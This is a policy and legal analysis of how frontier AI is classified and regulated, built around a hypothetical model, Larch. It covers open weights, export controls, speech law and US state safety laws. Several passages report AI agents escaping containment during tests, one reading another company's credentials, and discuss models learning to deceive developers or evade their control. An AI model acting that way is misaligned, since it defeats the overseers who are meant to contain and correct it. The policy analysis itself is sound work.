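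### Harms that a recall cannot undo

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that switching a model off afterwards cannot undo some harms, such as giving someone instructions for starting an epidemic. If Larch's successor also had a 1% chance of enabling an epidemic that cost $200 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion. A review that caught half of such models would prevent $1 billion of that loss, more than the $600 million cost of the delay.

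This result depends on the 1% probability, which nobody can estimate well. At 0.5%, the review prevents only $500 million in expected harm and is not worth the delay. If reviewers start while Dunmore is still training the model and hold up the release by only one month, the delay costs $200 million, and the review is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%.

Published or stolen weights also cannot be recalled. Some of the harm from agents that escape during a test cannot be undone either. OpenAI could shut down its prototype, but the prototype had already read Hugging Face's credentials. A test triggered by sale would come too late to prevent that harm. For most other faults in a hosted model, a recall works better than it does for cars, because Dunmore can correct every customer's copy at once without anyone having to bring it in.

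Once the hospital and the water company rely on Larch, a regulator's order to switch it off would put them through the two-day outage again, so officials would hesitate to give that order for anything short of a disaster. If the regulator refused to allow the release before these customers had connected to the model, it would only delay them.

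## Open publication under each classification

Dunmore publishes Larch's weights, along with papers and some code that give a reader much less. Anyone who wants to use a method described in a paper still needs engineers, data and thousands of chips, though training code saves some of the engineering. The weights are the finished model, which a hospital, a student or a criminal with suitable machines can run the same day.

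### Publishing by label

Classifying frontier AI as research favours publication, because other scientists can check a result only if they can see how it was produced. Open weights let them check models too. An outside researcher can experiment on her own copy of Larch without asking permission, and Dunmore cannot change the model between her experiments. The 玉渊谭天 commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* points out that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training it, so open weights let many more institutions look for flaws. Repairing those flaws is harder, because nobody can correct the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

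Product law assumes that the maker can warn customers and recall the product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a seller who discovers a danger after the sale may have to warn people about it, but only if, among other conditions, the seller can identify them and they could act on the warning. Dunmore knows which hospitals have accounts for hosted Larch. It does not know who downloaded the weights, who got copies from someone else, or which products now contain them under another name. The duty to warn is therefore weakest for the downloaded weights, which Dunmore also has the least power to correct.

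The infrastructure label can support either withholding or publishing model weights. Someone worried about sabotage would withhold them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation includes weights in the AI sector it wants the government to protect. Someone worried about fair access would publish them, since Dunmore cannot overcharge, disconnect or discriminate against a customer who has a copy. A hospital running Larch on its own machines would have been able to keep using it during the two-day outage.

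### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for developers who publish their models openly. To qualify, a developer must release the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

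This relief is not available for the most capable models, such as Larch, so publishing the weights does not exempt Dunmore from any obligations. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers also do not qualify if they charge for the model, allow only research use, or make large companies negotiate a separate licence. The Act has another open-source exclusion for AI systems built on models, but it does not cover high-risk uses, so Dunmore's recruitment tool would need a conformity assessment even if Dunmore gave it away.

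The guidelines cover what happens to a model after its release in less detail. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider of that model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Retraining Larch to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. An outsider who does this takes on none of a model provider's duties, and Dunmore no longer controls the copy.

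The Product Liability Directive instead excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, however capable the software is. A student who posts a small medical model as a hobby is not liable under the directive. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects and the student is not. A patient harmed by the product can therefore still sue the company.

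Dunmore would find it hard to argue that its release is non-commercial. The directive's recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in return and uses the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The recitals don't mention free weights that advertise a paid service, so the courts may have to decide, but a company with billions in revenue has a weak case for being treated as non-commercial. If the directive does apply, Dunmore can be liable for failing to supply a safety update it could have provided. It is not responsible if a user ignores the update, which is a reasonable rule given that nobody can recall weights.

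### American export rules

The Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's main export rules, do not apply to most technology and software that is already public. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Dunmore can therefore post a paper on training methods even if a Chinese laboratory will read it.

The exemption for published work suits papers better than weights. Officials can reasonably worry less about a published paper, since foreign scientists would probably have reached the same result and Americans gain from the exchange. But weights become more dangerous as more people have them. A control that exempted published weights would stop Dunmore from sending Larch privately to one foreign customer but allow it to publish Larch for everyone.

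The United States briefly had such a rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not apply to published weights or to closed models less powerful than the best published one, on the sensible ground that restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download would protect nobody. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime, which removed the only American export control written specifically for model weights.

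Federal policy has since encouraged publication. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more American open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on them instead of Chinese ones. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

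### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft combines elements of all three classifications. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, much as published research is exempt in America, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies could also still sell the finished product, by offering access to a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface. The strictest rules concern infrastructure. China would ban the export of agents that serve key information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

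China's commerce ministry told reporters that technology is exported when it moves from China to another country (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts as an export. Publishing one as open source also counts, but gets an automatic licence, with approval more or less on filing. AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself would be on the prohibited list, and AI that helps to find software flaws would need a licence.

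According to 玉渊谭天, an account tied to Chinese state television, the draft's criteria for a powerful model include more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten most capable models. The account also reported on 22 October that the leading developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the interim rules and completed open-source releases.

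Like the American framework, the draft restricts publication less than private transfer. The Chinese government does this deliberately, because it wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models. But publication would still require an automatic licence, and officials who see every release in advance could later become slower to approve them. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that the authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final version takes effect.

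### The House report on Chinese open weights

American politicians have worried more about model weights entering the country than leaving it. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation also examined whether American businesses had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

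The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove. An engineer can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

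*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure functions, an "AI bill of materials" showing which models a product contains, and an American open-weight programme. The bill of materials would give open weights some of the traceability that product law assumes, and would help with American models too. If the hospital's software supplier had to disclose that its tool contained Larch, Dunmore could at least publish a warning that the hospital would recognise as applying to its software.

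The comparison with Huawei is fair on the difficulty of tracing models but weaker on dependence. A mobile network needs its supplier for parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt or falls into a dispute with the US government. The committees point out that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement raises the price of the next version but doesn't disable the last one, and the developer would also lose its European exemption under the Commission's guidelines. The stronger concern is that training may have given a model flaws or behaviours that ordinary tests miss, which is a good reason to keep an untested model away from a water company's pumps, whoever made it.

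The report also warns about what attackers can do with published weights. It cites a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that an American competitor judged able to build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Barring the model from federal contracts would not stop attackers, who are not federal contractors. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that restricts what Americans may export to the company, not who may download its models.

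### Whether code and weights are speech

If Congress tried to stop Dunmore from publishing Larch's weights, Dunmore could invoke the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech in advance rather than penalize it afterwards.

The main precedents concern encryption software, which the government once controlled as a munition. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression when cryptographers used it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then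 withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter containing the code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful.

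Mark and Scher argue from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, read them and teach them to one another. They think it probably does not protect weights, because people don't discuss a trillion parameters one by one, and because weights instruct a machine as object code, the machine-readable form of a program, does. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the judges ruled only on source code.

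Researchers who study how models work could also object that they learn a great deal from weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech even when its main purpose is to make a computer do something, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did. A court could likewise accept that Larch's weights convey something to specialists and still allow a restriction aimed at Larch's ability to design a toxin.

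### Licensing a release and keeping research secret

Mark and Scher distinguish a law that makes AI research secret from a law that requires approval before a developer releases a model. They consider the secrecy law a classic prior restraint, like the order the Nixon administration sought in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication. Under the standard associated with that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

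In 1979, the government persuaded one federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. The judge knew how destructive hydrogen bombs were, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They doubted that speculative risks would be enough to justify a similar order.

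They classify a licence to release weights as an administrative prior restraint, closer to a parade permit. Courts accept such schemes if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify a refusal. The requirements are lighter if the rule is neutral about content. But a test of whether Larch will explain how to make a bioweapon examines what Larch says, so a court might demand a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

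Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that a licensing law could meet this demand. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the law in *Holder* covered help coordinated with named groups, while Dunmore posts weights for the whole world without coordinating with anyone. The Court also stressed that people could still speak independently in those groups' favour.

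Mark and Scher argue convincingly that a licence for model releases would do better in court than a secrecy rule for papers, but whether it would survive is untested. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech, and the court in *Garcia* left the question about output open. Mark and Scher also conclude that no federal agency has authority to restrict open weights, and that courts would require Congress to grant it in clear terms.

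### A lead of three months

In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap may be longer for hacking, at about five months based on the House Homeland Security Committee's comparison of the Zhipu model with Mythos Preview.

Suppose Larch is at the public frontier, and publishing its weights would help criminals do an extra $20 million of damage a month and bring hospitals and researchers $30 million a month in benefits. If an equally capable Chinese model will appear in three months whatever Dunmore does, withholding the weights prevents $60 million of harm and forgoes $90 million of benefit. Without the Chinese model, both figures would be larger in the same proportion. A short lead therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit at stake, but doesn't change which is larger. Delay is worth more if defenders use the three months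 to repair the flaws that Larch can find, since that also reduces the harm from the Chinese model.

The short lead is a bigger problem for a licensing agency. By Mark and Scher's account, White House review of a significant federal rule can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days or more, and a second review up to 90 days. Revising the agency's criteria could therefore take 210 days or more, about seven months, while open models could catch up with the models that prompted the revision in three months. Congress could exempt the agency from much of this procedure, but an American licence would still not bind the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open weights. Security for unreleased models is more useful because they have a longer lead over the open models a thief could download for free.

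### The withheld cryptography results

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

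Treating the work as research explains why the companies looked for weaknesses. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and the statement calls such testing best practice. But cryptographers normally publish their results so that others can check the attack and design something better. Anthropic had recently followed this practice by publishing papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject. Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous results secret, as Szilard's colleagues did, so this work can be secret and still be scientific. But the usual argument for leaving research free is that society benefits from reading it, and with secret work that argument applies only later or not at all.

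Product law explains part of the testing, since the companies say they want to know what their models can do before releasing them. It has little bearing on their silence about the weaknesses, because a manufacturer's duty to warn concerns dangers in its own product. These weaknesses are in mathematics that predates both companies and that other people rely on.

The reasoning of critical infrastructure protection fits best. Someone finds a flaw in a system that everyone depends on, tells the government, keeps the details from attackers and gives operators time to replace the system. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. But the infrastructure they are protecting is the internet's cryptography. Calling Larch infrastructure would not have required Dunmore to report such a discovery or forbidden it to publish one, and neither company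 needed the label to act as it did.

Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which they can do because they control the models. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, withholding the method would achieve little, since anyone could use the model to find it again. Secrecy helps only until open models can repeat the work. The three-month gap is a poor guide to when that will happen, because it was measured between public models, while the discoveries came from unreleased ones.

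The government did not have to order either company to keep quiet. To stop a university mathematician who found the same weaknesses from publishing them, officials would have to ask a judge for a classic prior restraint. Her lawyer would quote the joint statement, which says the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The government could answer that this is true because nobody has published the methods.

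## Rules aimed at the developer instead of the label

American officials would have trouble stopping Dunmore from publishing Larch's weights. Three states have instead passed laws requiring large developers to explain publicly how they handle the most serious risks. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

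None of these laws classifies a frontier model as research, a product or infrastructure. California's law is in the state's Business and Professions Code, New York's amends the general business law, and Illinois legislators titled theirs "An Act concerning business". The laws cover Dunmore because of its revenue and the size of its models.

### Three similar laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates. New York and Illinois adopted both thresholds.

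California's legislators weakened their bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. New York's bill also started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". An amendment then aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended text.

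Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table compares the three laws, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the source for SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Same | Same |
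| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Much as in California |
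| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Filing before operating | No | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at accredited New York institutions, and the Empire AI research consortium | None |
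| Can victims sue under the law? | No; only the attorney general can seek fines | No | No |

Levi and colleagues see the laws as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The second description fits Dunmore's experience better. Dunmore can write one framework for all three states, and a report that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will also be in time for California. All three states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The separate work is mainly the Illinois audit and the statements and payments that New York and Illinois require.

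### What the duties cover

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights, whether and how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of internal use. Dunmore chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply by doing little, although critics can read what it promised.

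When Dunmore releases a new model, it must also publish a report that gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes its risk assessments. It may publish the report on the day of release, and nobody has to approve the model.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define in nearly identical words. It is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

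The poisoning of the town's water might not qualify. Several hundred people fell ill, but a man was directing Larch throughout, so Larch did not act without oversight. Expert-level help counts only if it is for a weapon, and a court would have to decide whether a town's own treatment chemicals could be a weapon.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 breaches injured nobody. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a flaw, which is not obviously deception, and Anthropic's models used an internet connection the company had left open by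 mistake. Both companies could argue that these laws would not have required a report. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident more broadly and probably covers both cases.

The fines are small. If Dunmore earns $10 billion a year, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to $300 million. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

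The revenue threshold also exempts some developers that deserve attention. Suppose a company raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model as capable as Larch, and uses it only to design the next one. Because it has no revenue, it doesn't need a framework or have to report its internal use to the state. A revenue threshold reflects product lawyers' assumption that a company becomes important when it has customers.

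### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers

The best-developed argument for this kind of law came two months before California passed its version. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that a company's characteristics should determine whether special rules apply to it. Dean Ball is the analyst who opposes governing AI mainly through tort law, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, so it would include a company with no customers.

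The main opponents of developer-focused rules want the law to regulate what people do with AI. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. They think bills like California's and New York's risk imposing costs on other states that far outweigh the local benefits. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe a more general version of this position, associated with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise relies mainly on voluntary standards.

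Ball and Ramakrishnan's first premise is that some of the most serious risks arise before anyone buys or uses a model. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and its eventual users will have little chance of noticing. Other risks come from the developer's conduct. A company could let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

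Someone who favours regulating uses can reply that internal use is also a use. A law against letting software break into other people's computers applies to Dunmore's laboratory as well as its customers, and does not require Dunmore to publish a framework. Such a law would deal well with the July breaches if it covered harm no human intended, which the main federal hacking statute apparently does not. It would do little about the stolen training method, because the thief may be beyond the reach of American law by the time anyone uses the method.

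The next premise is that models change too fast for legislators to define the dangerous ones. In September 2024, just before the veto of SB 1047, the bill's critics and supporters were arguing about its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to work on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold.

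Counting the operations is difficult too. Suppose Dunmore uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training text with Larch, then 4 × 10²⁵ to train a small successor on that text. The successor is a frontier model only if the text generation counts, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The state laws mention later fine-tuning but not generating training text, so two states could interpret the same words differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject a definition based on dangerous abilities, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities.

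Opponents reply that uses are easier to define than models. People understood hiring and lending long before computers existed, and agencies already regulate both. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer by citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the ad.

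That example is a stronger argument against the bill than against regulating uses. An ordinary discrimination law forbids an employer to reject applicants because of their race, whether the decision came from Larch, a spreadsheet or a prejudiced manager, so it doesn't have to define AI. But legislators can write such a law only for uses they already know are harmful, and they can't list the harmful uses of abilities that Larch's developers haven't discovered yet.

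Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a government can examine a company's conduct even when it cannot define or measure the company's models. They note that bad management at a drug manufacturer will not normally make a batch more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a bank's failings can make a safe account risky overnight. Dunmore is more like the bank, since it can alter hosted Larch at any time. Only five to ten American companies were building such systems, so a small agency could follow all of them. Developers could report regularly on new abilities and precautions, without anyone having to decide whether the latest update counted as a new model.

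The most serious objection is that examining a company's conduct can give false comfort. Federal examiners supervised Silicon Valley Bank and found weaknesses in its management before it collapsed in 2023. An AI developer may likewise have excellent procedures and still have a dangerous model. An examiner at Dunmore's offices also will not see a hospital using Larch carelessly, but a rule for hospitals would cover careless use no matter who made the model.

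Winter and Bullock offer a partial answer. They want governments to collect information and build expertise now, without imposing detailed rules, so that they can regulate competently if serious dangers appear. An examination of Dunmore serves that purpose if officials learn something from it, even if it doesn't prove that Dunmore is safe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly supports mandatory transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. These arguments justify reporting duties better than they justify relying on developer rules alone.

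The state laws only partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice. They require quarterly reports on internal use, as a law aimed at companies should. But they still use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which companies are covered, and companies must publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Each company must explain in its framework how it decides what counts as a substantial modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted this kind of mixed design as a sensible intermediate step.

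They also concede that developer rules could miss dangerous models made by smaller companies, and that they have no very good answer to this. The problem is pressing because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. Regulating Dunmore closely does nothing to stop an attacker from using a model that someone else published.

### Leicht's case against the product view

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Is Not A Product*, arguing that product regulation cannot handle autonomous action, trade-offs between fields, or the combined effects of many products.

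Leicht illustrates the trade-offs with a model that can tutor children and also help criminals. Both uses rely on the same general knowledge and skill at explaining things, so a regulator cannot remove one ability and keep the other. Each interest group sees only its own part of the problem. Bank regulators worry about scams and biosecurity experts about pathogens, and together they may restrict the model so heavily that nobody gets the tutor. Leicht adds that liability does not give a company credit for the people its product helped.

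This overstates how one-sided product law is. Juries already count a design's advantages under the risk-benefit test, and drug regulators weigh a medicine's side effects against what it cures. Still, they consider one product and its intended purposes, and would not weigh a child's better schooling against a stranger's bank fraud. Leicht is right that product law has no place for that comparison, but the state laws don't provide for it either. They avoid the problem by leaving the decision to Dunmore, and nothing in them requires Dunmore to count the benefits of release.

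On autonomy, he argues that product law assigns blame between a maker and a user, but agents increasingly do things that neither chose. He expects some agents to serve many people at once, or to follow instructions too vague to make anyone responsible for the result. He agrees with Ball that strict liability for unpredictable actions could stop developers from releasing agents at all, since it improves safety only if the developer can reduce the risk.

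The law already applies strict liability to some unpredictable agents. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was sound and the keeper did nothing to prompt the attack. As with blasting, strict liability discourages the activity itself, so it can be useful even where taking more care would make no difference. Leicht's case against strict liability for AI agents therefore depends less on their autonomy than on his expectation that they will do a great deal of good.

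His argument about combined effects is the strongest. Many people blame smartphones and social media for declining mental health among teenagers. If they are right, no single phone or app caused the decline, and a regulator checking each one before launch would have found nothing wrong. AI companions could have a similar effect. Product rules also miss models that a company uses only internally, and they may not restrain a company that feels forced by competition to release an unsafe product.

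Rules for developers deal with the last two problems better than with the first. A developer's safety framework can cover internal use, but a review of one company will not reveal the combined effect of ten companies' chatbots on teenagers. The state laws exclude such effects because they define a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a single incident. Leicht also wants policy on who controls data, computing power and models. He accepts that his approach would fail to prevent some scams, job losses and crimes.

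### Larch under the state laws

If Dunmore has more than $500 million in revenue and Larch took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the laws would affect some of Larch's six stages more than others from 2028, when all the provisions apply.

Dunmore's training run in California needs no permission, but the company must already have a framework that includes protection for unreleased weights. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its owners, offices and contacts, and paid its share of the state's costs. Dunmore must file in both because it sells its older models there. Neither law gives officials a ground for refusing a complete statement, though the filing resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

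The laws cover internal use more clearly than product law does. Dunmore's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and every three months Dunmore must send each state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. If Dunmore has done no assessment, it has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework.

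Dunmore must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. The laws set no rules for containing a model during a hacking test. The annual Illinois audit might catch a containment failure if Dunmore's framework promised to keep test machines off the internet. The auditor can see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in Dunmore or be paid according to the result. That is a stronger position than METR had at Anthropic. But the auditor only has to check whether Dunmore followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Dunmore may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

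The laws are clearest about the first release, when Dunmore must publish its report. In all three states, giving Larch to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as release, and Illinois also exempts giving it out mainly for research. Dunmore can therefore let a university test Larch before publishing the report.

Publishing the weights nine months later may not trigger a new report. Making a model available for copying counts as deployment, but a report is due only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, and customers have already been using the same weights through the hosted service. Publishing the weights, which Dunmore can never reverse, could therefore require less new paperwork than a major update to the chatbot. Dunmore would still have to follow whatever its framework says about open weights.

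The laws add almost nothing when the hospital, bank and water company come to depend on Larch. Dunmore still has to maintain its framework and report critical safety incidents, but a two-day outage counts as one only if it results from something like a catastrophic cyberattack.

### What the laws leave to others

Each of the three laws states that its duties do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. People whom Larch harms can therefore still sue for negligence or a product defect, though judges still disagree over whether software is a product. Fines go to the state. California also lets employees who assess these risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but that right does not extend to people a model injures.

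The published frameworks could still help some claimants. Suppose Dunmore promised in its framework to run hacking tests only on isolated machines, but the machines were online. The freight company whose records Dunmore's agents scrambled could use the broken promise as evidence that Dunmore failed to take reasonable care. The patient whose allergy Larch left out of a summary would have no such promise to use, because the framework concerns catastrophes. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the townspeople could not get one from the state that way, although a court could probably order Dunmore to produce its copy. New York's law also expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

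Leaving compensation out of the statute is easier to defend than leaving out continuity of service. Courts already award compensation, however imperfectly, and a state can change its liability rules separately. No general law requires Dunmore to keep Larch running for the hospital or to warn the hospital before withdrawing the model. A state could add such a duty to the statute, using the same revenue threshold.

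### Whether this is infrastructure supervision under another name

A sceptic could say that the states have classified frontier AI as infrastructure without using the word. California and Illinois chose emergency management agencies to receive the reports. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and charges developers for the office's costs, much as the department charges the companies it supervises. The duties last as long as a company develops frontier models, whether or not it sells them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite banking as their precedent and nuclear regulation as the strictest form their approach could take.

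The state laws resemble the supervision of banks and utilities mostly in method. A bank supervisor can examine the books, order changes and close the bank, whereas the state agencies receive documents and the attorney general can sue for a fine. These laws do not let anyone inspect Dunmore's computers or stop a training run. The reasons for supervision also differ. Governments watch electricity companies closely because customers depend on them, but a developer comes under the state laws even if every customer could replace its model tomorrow. Legislators worried about what a model might do to the public, which is closer to the reason for supervising reactors than to the reason for regulating electricity prices.

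The sceptic's claim may become truer over time. New York's office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, and after several years of reading reports it may start asking for more power. But it would need new legislation to refuse a company permission to operate, or to make Dunmore restore the hospital's service before the trading firm's.

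## How AI companies describe their work

Frontier developers lobbied over these state laws while fighting lawsuits, raising money and asking governments for land and electricity. Critics often accuse them of changing how they describe their work to suit the audience, calling it research when legislators want to regulate development, a service when somebody sues, and infrastructure when they need power or finance.

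Any company that does several things will describe them in several ways, so using different labels proves little. Criticism would be fair if a company gave the same activity different labels for different audiences, and each label reduced what that audience could demand of the company.

### The fight over SB 1047

Companies had a strong reason to call their work research in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, because the bill would have imposed duties before training began. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. According to KQED, the attorney general would have received the plans and could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats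 to public safety.

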